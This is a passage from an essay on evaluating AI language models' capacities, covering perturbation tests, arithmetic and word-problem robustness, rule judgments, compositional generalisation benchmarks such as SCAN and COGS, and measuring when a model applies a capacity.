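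No single distance from training avoids both problems. It helps to choose changes for which the rival explanations of a success predict different results. In a blog post for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Voudouris illustrates this with a cat described by the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes. The cat opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing at the doorpost with her hind legs. If she understood the mechanism, she should be able to open a slightly different door. If she learned by trial and error, she would probably fail with a different latch, and if she relied on the colour of the door, she would probably fail after it was repainted.

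### Shortcuts in entailment and false-belief stories

A perturbation test applies this method to a model, using the same relevant and irrelevant changes as Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. Both kinds of change are necessary, because a model that always gives the same answer passes any test that uses only irrelevant changes. Flexibility also requires the answers to be right.

An early example involves the word-matching shortcut described above for judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models classified the second sentence as following from the first whenever the first contained all its words. This shortcut often works, but it fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". They wrote a test in which the shortcut gave the right answer for half the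 sentence pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. BERT, a 2018 Google model that did well on the standard benchmark, was nearly always right on the first half and did far worse than guessing on the second.

One can object that BERT had little opportunity to learn anything better than the shortcut, because its training examples included few pairs on which the shortcut failed. McCoy and colleagues found that adding such pairs to the training greatly improved the results, so the network's design was not solely at fault. Whatever the cause, the original model still lacked flexibility. BERT is tiny by current standards, and its scores don't indicate how newer models would perform.

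False-belief stories provide a second example. In one that Voudouris recounts, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character reads the label without looking inside. Several language models correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman (2023) then made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but the model he tested still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. GPT-4 did better on some stories but not on others. Fodor cites a study in which GPT-4 scored zero on two of five variants of a false-belief task and close to 100% on slightly different forms.

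The transparent bag case also requires the model to work out that people can see through the bag. A model could track beliefs well and still fail because it missed that step. A tester can check this by asking whether the character can see what is in the bag. If the model answers that she can see the popcorn but still says she believes the bag holds chocolate, its mistake is about belief.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

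The best-known perturbation test of mathematics is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, then tested 25 models on them.

The gap between a model's best and worst scores across the sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues regard this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but luck could produce much of it. If a model had an 85% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores over 50 such sets would typically differ by about 16 points. This expected gap would be smaller if some templates were much easier than others.

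For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was near the top of the range of that model's scores on the new sets, as one would expect if some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o and Llama3-8B did almost as well on the new sets as on the original questions.

Accuracy fell most when a question included an added clause that makes no difference to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190. Both Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy on questions with such clauses fell by over 65%. Showing the models eight worked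 versions of the same question, without the distracting clause, helped only some of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the comparison between original and reworded questions on 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and once they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. One of the eight, phi-2, did equally well on old and new questions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. For two others, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

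This considerably weakens the general claim about language models. The other 12 models may still have been affected, since with only 100 original questions a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant clauses, so their result does not address them.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked inside Llama-3.3-70B for the cause of that failure. They found signs that the model first strips away the story, then plans the operations, puts in the numbers and calculates. An irrelevant clause mainly disrupts the planning. When they strengthened a few of the components that work against the wrong plan, the model went back to answering correctly about half of the questions that the clause had made it get wrong. A model can therefore have a real method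 for word problems and still be easy to distract, which is a narrower fault than having no method.

Other research suggests that random rewording makes models look better than they are. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the names and numbers that would make each problem template hardest for a particular model. They estimated difficulty by how much the model's response differed from its own correct solutions to other versions of the problem. Accuracy dropped by up to five times as much as it did with random choices. The ratio at the start of this section is an average, so it can be high even if a model nearly always fails on some group of cases. This matters most when the cases that arise in use are not a random sample, for instance because someone is looking for weaknesses.

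All these re-examinations used open models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so we can't assume that current systems would show drops of the same size. Enevoldsen and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer 20 versions of each problem, then reviewed every template on which it went wrong to check whether the question was at fault. One template asked how much more likely one roll of a die was than another, without saying whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference.

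### Judging whether somebody broke a rule

The capacity to apply a rule is harder to test than arithmetic because people can disagree about the right answer. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) compares 13 models with people in five experiments. When people judge whether someone broke a rule, they consider both its text and its purpose. Suppose a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse. A model that has mastered the concept should respond to both factors and ignore incidental features of the question.

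In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated either published stories or new ones that were not online when the models were trained. One published story had a "No Dogs Permitted" sign, a guide dog and a naughty monkey. Its new counterpart had a "Dogs are forbidden" sign, a service dog and a squawking parrot. Text and purpose affected every model's ratings. People gave slightly less weight to the text in the new stories, and so did all four models. Nunes and colleagues had predicted no difference, and nobody had reported this effect before, so the models are unlikely to have copied it.

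However, the new stories had the same four kinds of rule as the old ones and similar characters. The result is good evidence that the models weren't copying published answers, but weaker evidence that they could handle an unfamiliar kind of rule, such as a tax exemption.

The second experiment tested four newer and smaller models and varied features that should not matter. It used four sets of instructions and sometimes reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree". These changes had some effect, but text and purpose still mattered under all of them. The correlation between a model's average ratings and those of people was never below 0.77 across all conditions, and its median was 0.91. A model that tended to choose high numbers for certain stories would have done badly on the reversed scale.

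The third and fourth experiments tested the effect of response time, which matters for people but should not matter for a model. People who have to answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who have to wait 15 seconds give more weight to its text. The researchers told models that they had four seconds, or that they must reflect for 15. The models produced a single number either way, so the instruction did not change how much computation they did. A model that had memorised the published findings might imitate the human pattern, while one that applied the concept could ignore the instruction.

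The instruction to hurry or wait did not change GPT-4o's or Llama's judgments. Gemini Pro judged that a breach of the text alone broke the rule in 54% of cases when hurried and 70% when told to wait. People shift in the same direction, but Gemini Pro's judgments about purpose did not change. Claude 3's judgments about purpose moved the opposite way from people's. All four smaller models reacted to the instruction, two of them in the same direction as people. Nunes and colleagues accept that those two raise a concern about memorisation, but note that the reactions depended much more on the wording of the instructions than the effects of text and purpose did. The models that reacted differently from people were probably not copying them, but they were still responding to something irrelevant, which counts against their flexibility.

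In the last experiment, five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, worked at low, medium or high "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much text a model writes for itself before answering. The setting made no detectable difference for most of them. Nunes and colleagues take this as a sign of fluency, since people who have mastered a concept rarely need to think for long to apply it.

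### Plus and quus

Every experiment described so far used a finite number of cases. Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein, which the stallholder's two rules illustrated earlier, raises the question of whether any finite number could be enough. As Barman and colleagues present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has only ever done a finite number of sums. Suppose that none of them included a number as large as 57.
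2. Define a rule called "quus". If *x* and *y* are both below 57, then *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*. Otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.
3. Every sum she has done fits both rules.
4. Her past use of the word "plus" therefore does not determine whether she meant plus or quus by it.
5. If the meaning of a word depends only on how people have used it, nothing makes 125 the right answer to "68 plus 57" rather than 5.

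The argument is about what makes her word "plus" stand for addition, not about whether 68 + 57 = 125. Similar rules are available for any other word, and a longer record doesn't help, because some rule will always depart from the usual one at a point the record has not reached. For a language model, the record is its training text together with any tests it has passed.

One reply to the sceptic is that what a person means by "plus" also depends on what she would say about sums she has never done. Barman and colleagues answer that the problem returns, because we would need a reason to think she is disposed to follow plus rather than quus beyond the cases we have seen. Another reply, from learning theory, is that a learner can reach the right rule by revising its guess as the sample grows. This assumes that the words keep the same meaning throughout, which the sceptic doubts.

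The most important reply for testing AI is that people face the same problem. Children have seen only a finite number of sums, yet we say that they can add. Kripke's own solution was that other people correct a speaker who goes wrong, and that this shared practice fixes which answers count as right. Barman and colleagues think people and models still differ, because a speaker is subject to continuing correction while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. But the difference seems smaller outside the test, where models are also corrected when users complain about wrong answers and developers train them further on responses that people have ranked. As Barman and colleagues say, though, such a practice settles which answer is correct without revealing what capacity produced it.

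The argument therefore cannot show that models lack an ability that people have. It also gives no reason to expect that models will fail outside their training range, although Barman and colleagues treat it as one. A finite record that fits many rules also fits the right one, and which rule a learner acquires depends on how it learns. The argument does show that passing a test excludes only the rival rules that give different answers to its questions, so some rivals always remain.

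### Tests of abstraction and recursion

Barman and colleagues propose testing two capacities that would allow a system to go beyond its examples. Abstraction replaces particular values with variables, and recursion applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output. (Whether models can recombine familiar parts is a related question with its own tests.)

The test of abstraction uses 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. It then has to apply its own formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them in tests, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485.

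Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the second problems in each pair when answering directly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. When the models had to use their own formula, the scores were 86.9% and 72.0%. The two models would have looked almost equal on an ordinary benchmark, although Qwen3-32B was much better at applying a general method to a new case.

The scores fell steeply when the problems contained 13-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. Much of the drop is probably a failure of arithmetic rather than abstraction. Qwen3-32B scored 43.5% on these problems using its own formula and 36.4% when it solved them directly. The models had no calculator, and the Qwen models ran with their step-by-step "thinking" mode off.

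For recursion, the models had to add two numbers column by column, following a procedure given in the prompt and writing down every step. Qwen3-32B's share of correct sums fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35 digits, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers to five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. In one case it wrote a row of zeros as its working and then gave the right total, 96,460, so it evidently had some other way of adding. Its answers are evidence that it can add short numbers, but its written steps are evidence that it can't reliably follow the procedure it was given, which is a different capacity.

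### Degrees of flexibility, and two ways of failing

Because flexibility is a ratio, it comes in degrees. Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* takes a similar view of intelligence in general. He counts behaviour as flexible if it changes appropriately in changed, novel or uncertain circumstances, and he thinks it can be more or less flexible. He prefers to set a threshold for intelligence rather than say that nearly every system is intelligent to some degree. The threshold is vague and depends on what the description is useful for. The same approach suits capacities. A shop needs a till that can add numbers of up to five or six digits, and it doesn't matter whether the till can add 30-digit numbers.

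Two systems with the same overall ratio can fail in different ways. Suppose a careful person adds long numbers by hand and gets each column right 99% of the time. She will get about 90% of ten-digit sums right, 82% of 20-digit sums and 67% of 40-digit sums. Her accuracy declines gradually because each extra column is one more chance to slip. Barman and colleagues expect this sort of decline from a system that has learned a rule. They trained several small models to add and found something else:

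| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that range | With 1–2 more digits | With 3–4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Occasional slips can't explain a fall in accuracy from 76% to zero when the numbers grow by a digit or two. Barman and colleagues take such a collapse as a sign that the model has learned patterns specific to the range of numbers it was trained on instead of the rule for addition.

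A system that fails on new cases may not be following the rule, but a system that does follow it can also fail. A pocket calculator with room for eight digits adds correctly up to that limit and returns an error beyond it. A printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 also fails at 13 × 12, but because it only lists answers. One way to tell such cases apart is to remove the suspected limit without teaching the rule. A bigger display would let the calculator add longer numbers, but printing the table on a bigger sheet of paper would not give it any new answers.

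The third row of the table reports a test close to this experiment. The markers showed which column each digit belonged to but not how to add or carry. With them, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on slightly longer numbers rose from zero to 73%, so at least part of the original collapse came from losing track of the columns. Accuracy still fell to 34% when the numbers grew by another two digits, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them.

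The way a system fails also affects how far a tester can extrapolate from results within the tested range. If accuracy declines gradually, someone who tests sums of 10, 20 and 30 digits can see the decline early and estimate what will happen at 35. But Lucie-7B scored 98.6% on numbers of up to 30 digits and got most sums wrong at 31 or 32, which a tester could not have predicted from the first score. When such a collapse is possible, a tester has to try cases at least as long, hard or unusual as those the system will meet in use.

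## Tests of compositional generalisation

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts. Testers can define it more exactly than other kinds of flexibility, because they can make up a language with a short list of words and rules. They know every sentence the language allows and what each one means. If they also train the model themselves, they know which sentences it has seen, so they can tell which test cases are new and which are relevant.

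### Thoughts with reusable parts

The philosopher Gareth Evans stated the underlying idea in 1982 and called it the Generality Constraint. Queloz explains it in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* using Evans's examples. If someone can think that John is happy and has a conception of being sad, she must also have the conceptual resources to think that John is sad. In general, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which she has a conception.

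Queloz adapts an example from the philosopher Andy Clark to show why this is plausible. A robot says "The cat is on the mat" whenever it meets a cat on a mat, and can say nothing else. It would be odd to credit the robot with exactly one thought. Unless it can also deal with a mat on a cat, or a cat somewhere else, there is little reason to suppose it is thinking about cats or mats at all.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar observation to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. They called the observation systematicity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

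1. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and people's abilities to understand sentences generally come in such groups.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Suppose that thoughts consist of symbols, with one each for John, Mary and loving, and that the mind has rules for arranging them. A mind that can form one of the two thoughts then has everything it needs to form the other.
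4. A neural network has only nodes and connections of various strengths. Someone could wire it to represent both thoughts, but could equally well wire it to represent only one.
5. Symbols therefore explain systematicity, and neural networks as such do not.
6. So the mind works with symbols, and a neural network can at best describe the machinery that carries out the work.

Evans and Jerry Fodor disagreed about whether a mind that can grasp that Mary loves John must also be able to grasp that John loves Mary. Evans's constraint makes this ability a condition for having the first thought at all. Fodor thought a mind could in principle have one thought without the other, but that no such minds happened to exist. By Evans's standard, a model that cannot recombine the parts of a thought never had the thought, whereas Fodor's view leaves open the possibility that it did.

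### From "walk twice" to "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. Suppose its training includes these three pairs:

- "walk" → WALK
- "walk twice" → WALK WALK
- "jump" → JUMP

The network then has to carry out "jump twice". It can answer JUMP JUMP if it has worked out that "*x* twice" means doing *x* two times, but it has no basis for an answer if it stored "walk twice" as a single unit.

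Longer commands need several rules. For "jump around left after jump twice", the learner starts with the part following "after", which gives JUMP JUMP. "Jump around left" means turning left before each of four jumps, so the learner then adds LTURN JUMP four times, for ten actions in total.

SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and testing in several ways. They tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation. The best networks had these average scores:

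| What was new in the test | Score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on it only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on it only by itself | 1.2% |

The first score is less impressive than it looks, because a training set chosen at random contains commands very similar to nearly every test command. Even when Lake and Baroni trained a network on 2% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in training, about eight times on average.

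The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative. In the training set, the action LTURN appeared in the output for many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only in the output for "jump" itself. When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations containing "jump" to the training set, the score on other such combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but they needed many more examples than someone who knew the rule for "twice" would.

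The results on "turn left" were odd even though the score was good. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the longer command would almost certainly understand the shorter one.

A high score on SCAN would also not settle whether a system can generalise compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, showed that the test does not necessarily require strong generalisation. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) summarise that work as showing that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without any systematic method.

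### New words and new sentence structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, which a network must translate into logical formulas. For "A cat smiled", the right answer is cat(*x*<sub>1</sub>) AND smile.agent(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>), which means roughly that there is a cat and an event of smiling, and the cat is the one who smiles.

The networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of familiar types. On 21 types of new combination, they averaged between 16% and 35%. Some of these types put a familiar word into a familiar structure for the first time (lexical generalisation). A network might see "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and then have to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog".

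The networks scored almost zero on the other types, which need a new structure (structural generalisation). The training sentences used phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as the object of a verb, but the networks then had to interpret "The cake on the table burned". The training sentences also had at most two levels of nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", while the test sentences had three to twelve. People can understand three to five levels, according to studies that Kim and Linzen cite, but the networks failed even at those depths.

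A network could also fail because of the notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affect the scores, although the test is supposed to be about meaning. Millière and Buckner report that standard networks do significantly better on the structural types after changes to the training data that don't alter the meanings. The scores near zero are therefore weak evidence about whether a network can interpret nested sentences. But notation doesn't explain every failure. Kim and Linzen found the right structure with the wrong numbering in only 0.5% of the errors on deeper nesting, while in about 90% the network stopped too early.

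### Practice at learning new languages

Six years after SCAN appeared, its designers reported a network that could pass the "jump" test. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own made-up language. In each task, the network received some examples of the language and had to translate new combinations. Word meanings kept changing, so remembering them from earlier tasks did not help. The network had to get better at working out meanings from examples and combining them, which is why the method is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

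Lake and Baroni gave the same test to people. In one version of its language, "dax" stands for a red circle, "wif" for a green one and "lug" for a blue one. Three other words work as instructions:

- "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" gives three red circles.
- "Blicket" puts the second colour between two circles of the first, so "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green.
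- "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red.

Someone who has learned all this can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue, green, red, green.

The 25 participants gave exactly the right answer in 80.7% of cases, and the network did so in 82.4%. When the answer had to be longer than any in the examples, people were right in 72.5% of cases and the network in 77.8%. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so people's mistakes were not due to forgetting them. In about a quarter of their wrong answers, people gave one circle for each word, as if "fep" were a colour. The network often made the same mistake, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included errors of this kind in its training.

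Networks trained in a similar way for the older tests had an error rate of 0.22% on the "jump" test and 0.87% on the lexical part of COGS. Their error rate was 100% on SCAN's long commands and on the three structural types in COGS.

### Five properties with one name

The 2023 results are less puzzling if "compositional" does not name a single property. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, distinguish five things that researchers have meant by it:

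| Property | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Recombines known words and rules | It knows "brown dog" and "black cat", and understands "brown cat" |
| Productivity | Handles longer sequences than it saw in training | It knows "Noah danced" and "Emma said that Noah danced", and understands "Lucas knew that Emma said that Noah danced" |
| Substitutivity | Treats synonyms alike | It gives "sofa" and "couch" the same meaning in any sentence |
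| Localism | Works out each part separately before the whole | It gives the same answer for 14 − (2 + 3) as for 14 − 5 |
| Overgeneralisation | Applies a rule even to its exceptions | It produces "goed" instead of "went" |

Lake and Baroni's networks did well on systematicity but, on the older tests, failed completely on productivity. Calling them either compositional or not compositional leaves out one of these results.

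Some of the five tests are not even standards of success. "Goed" is a mistake, although it is good evidence that a child has learned the past tense rule. Localism suits arithmetic better than English. In English, "Peter thinks that…" can be true when followed by one statement and false when followed by a logically equivalent one, because Peter may not realise that they are equivalent.

### Longer, deeper and rarer combinations

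Commercial language models have seen almost every kind of sentence, so researchers have trained smaller models on tasks they control, or combined increasing numbers of parts that a model already handles well.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a flaw in the usual definition of a new combination. They trained small transformers to apply chains of operations to strings of letters. One operation keeps only the vowels, and another returns the most frequent letter. Applying both to "banana" gives "a" in either order. A model trained on one order can therefore answer correctly for the other without combining anything.

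Models that gave only a final answer were at least 70% accurate when every chain in the test was equivalent to one from training, but their accuracy was close to zero when none was. Pruthi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they further trained Llama 3-8B to predict the output of real programs. The model improved a lot on programs that did the same job as ones in the new training set, but only slightly on others. They conclude that a combination should count as new only if it does something that no trained combination does.

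Models trained to write out the intermediate results did much better. They were nearly perfect on new chains of the length they were trained on, including chains that were new in the stricter sense. They did worse on chains of other lengths, and when an operation appeared at a position where it had been rare in training.

Combining more parts can lower a model's accuracy by more than the difficulty of the parts would suggest. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) builds web tasks from ten basic components. As the number of components in a task rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19% and GPT-4o-mini's from 97% to 46%. If each component had added the same independent chance of failure, the rates at eight components would have been about 65% and 92%. The paper's method raised the actual rates to 61% and 88%, close to those predictions,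 so the models could evidently do most of the combined tasks under better conditions.

The number of steps in a task does not reliably predict its difficulty. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a model trained to link facts in two-step chains scored 90.7% on three-step chains and 88.0% on five-step chains. But *Composition Collapse* (2026) describes models that reliably recalled each fact and still failed to link them. The failure rate varied by up to 66 percentage points depending on how the task was structured, even when the number of steps stayed the same.

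Scores on coding tasks can drop suddenly rather than gradually as complexity increases. In one test in *Playing Psychic* (2026), where models fill in missing blocks of code, DeepSeek-R1 scored 69% at the first of three levels of complexity, 17% at the second and 16% at the third. Some failures at the higher levels occurred because a model got stuck repeating itself until it reached its length limit.

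GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are far behind the best current systems, which would probably do better on the same tasks. However, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models on applying rules and still found errors, mostly on rules with three levels of exceptions. For example, a library might fine people for late returns but exempt students, unless someone else has reserved the book, in which case students are fined too unless they were ill. The models made no such errors on rules with only two levels of simple alternatives.

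Some of these limits come from how a model organises its work. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares a model that writes its reasoning as one long text with a model that opens a separate workspace for each part of the problem. Both were almost perfect on problems no longer than those in training. On longer problems, the first model's accuracy fell sharply, while the second's mostly held up because it had divided the problems into parts no longer than those in training. Its accuracy dropped only when the parts exceeded that length.

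A sudden collapse can also have a simple mechanical cause. The small model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) had to determine whether a chain of links connected two points. Information could travel along only one link per step of computation, so with even one step too few, the model's accuracy fell to chance. On nested logical expressions, which don't have this constraint, its accuracy declined slowly and stayed above 90% at nearly twice the depth it was trained on. On the linking task, a tester would learn more by allowing extra steps than by adding questions.

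### A list that covers a whole language

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that no score on such tests could answer the 1988 challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could behave systematically, since they thought one could implement a symbolic system. They wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with exactly four sentences, such as "Ann saw Ann", "Ann saw Bill", "Bill saw Ann" and "Bill saw Bill". A list of these sentences and their meanings covers the whole language. No behavioural test could show that a system was using the list rather than composing the meanings from their parts, because there are no further combinations to try. A list may well also be the most efficient way to store such a small language.

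Suppose that everyone who speaks this language understands all four sentences. An analysis into two names and a verb explains why, because anyone who has those parts and the rule for arranging them can form all four. The list does not explain it, since a list could just as well contain only three.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that Lake and Baroni's 2023 network does not even behave systematically. They gave it 100 random instructions in the language of coloured circles and tried every pairing of words with colours. It was always right on 51, always wrong on 25 and inconsistent on the rest. On one instruction, its accuracy was 62% when the word it had to use in a new way meant green and 16% when the word meant yellow, although the colour should make no difference. It could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one for repeating it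 once or nine times.

These results weaken the claim that the network had learned a general method. They do not show that the network is less systematic than people, because nobody has given people the same 100 instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, which is hard to doubt when the task is to repeat something nine times.

The best reply to their argument about explanation is that symbolic theories do not fully explain systematicity either, a point that *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits to the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. Reusable symbols do not guarantee systematicity, because a machine could have separate symbols for John, Mary and loving and still run a program that produces "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John".

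Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone could build such a machine, but point out that it would need an extra rule to block the second sentence. Without that rule, a symbolic system is systematic by default. This is a good answer, but it makes the symbolic explanation depend on simplicity instead of necessity, and a defender of neural networks can make a similar argument. If a network constantly meets new combinations in training, reusable parts will work better than a list, so training should favour them. Lake and Baroni suggest that incentive and practice may make children more systematic too. Whether training has this effect is an empirical question, and the failure of Lake and Baroni's own network at nine repetitions suggests that training made it only partly systematic.

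Much of this dispute can be set aside when deciding whether a particular model has a capacity. People knew that swallows could fly long before anyone could explain how. Similarly, a model may be able to recombine words reliably even if nobody can explain why models of its type should have that ability. Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiments do bear on the question, because the network failed in some relevant cases.

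### Necessary, sufficient or neither

If a model passes a good test of recombination, it cannot have only stored whole sentences, and few other tests rule out a rival explanation so clearly. The test must use a language with too many sentences to list, and the new combinations must do something that the trained ones did not.

Passing one of these tests is not enough to support a general claim. The networks that solved the "jump" test got all of SCAN's long commands wrong. A competent speaker also has to know when a rule does not apply. One can say "Emma gave the museum the book" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", and Kim and Linzen note that COGS includes only cases in which the rule applies.

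Some ability to recombine seems necessary, at least for capacities that are general by definition. Understanding "twice", for example, means understanding it after any verb one knows. But a model need not pass every test, or get full marks on any, because by that standard people would not understand language either. People got about a fifth of the answers wrong in Lake and Baroni's experiment, with the examples in front of them, and they probably lose track of sentences nested much more than five levels deep.

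Failing even a well-designed test does not prove that a system lacks the competence, and Vegner and colleagues think that settling the question requires looking inside the network. The pattern of failures still gives some indication. Someone who loses track of a sentence at the sixth "said that" has the capacity but has reached its limit. If someone can follow the instructions "walk twice" and "jump" but not "jump twice", they have learned "walk twice" only as a fixed phrase.

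## Aptness: using a capacity when the situation calls for it

To catch a dangerous pair of drugs while tidying up a discharge letter, a language model first has to notice that there is something to check, and then it has to get the answer right. Aptness makes both demands:

hit rate = (share of the situations calling for the capacity in which the system uses it) × (share of those uses that succeed)

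Suppose two models each read 100 letters that contain a dangerous pair of drugs, and each correctly warns about 57 of them. The first model checked the drugs in only 60 letters and wrongly judged the pair safe in 3. The second checked them in 95 letters but wrongly judged the pair safe in 38. A reminder to check the drugs could help the first model a great deal, but the second would still misjudge many of the pairs.

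A system can also err by using a capacity when the situation does not call for it. A model that attached a warning to every letter would never miss a dangerous pair, but doctors would soon stop reading its warnings. A test therefore also needs safe letters, and the false-alarm rate is the share of these that receive a warning.

The table below gives invented figures for four models. Each model reads 100 letters with a dangerous pair of drugs and 100 without, and nobody mentions drug safety. In a separate exam, each model answers direct questions about whether two drugs are safe together.

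| Model (invented figures) | Correct when asked | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 95% | 90% | 4% |
| QUIET | 95% | 16% | 2% |
| NOISY | 95% | 84% | 50% |
| RANDOM | 95% | 30% | 30% |

The exam doesn't distinguish between these models, although a hospital would want only the first. Even ALERT might be a nuisance where dangerous pairs are rare. If 10 letters in 1,000 contained a dangerous pair, ALERT would flag about nine of those 10 along with 40 safe letters, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be false.

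What a situation calls for depends on the purpose of the task. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) imagined a pupil, a proofreader and an optician's patient who are all told to read a paragraph carefully. The pupil should follow the argument, the proofreader should find the misprints, and the patient should report how sharp the letters look. Similarly, a wrong total should be corrected in an invoice but may be intentional in a novel, where it can show that a character is a swindler. Anyone who measures hits and false alarms first has to decide what response each case calls for.

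### Sosa's archer and huntress

In *Knowing full well*, the philosopher Ernest Sosa (2008) uses "apt" in another sense. He judges an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. If a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back into the bull's-eye, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because its success was due to the wind.

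A shot can be apt in this sense even if the situation didn't call for it. Sosa says that even a murderer's shot may be excellent as a shot. His term also applies to a single performance, whereas hit rates and false-alarm rates describe a pattern over many situations.

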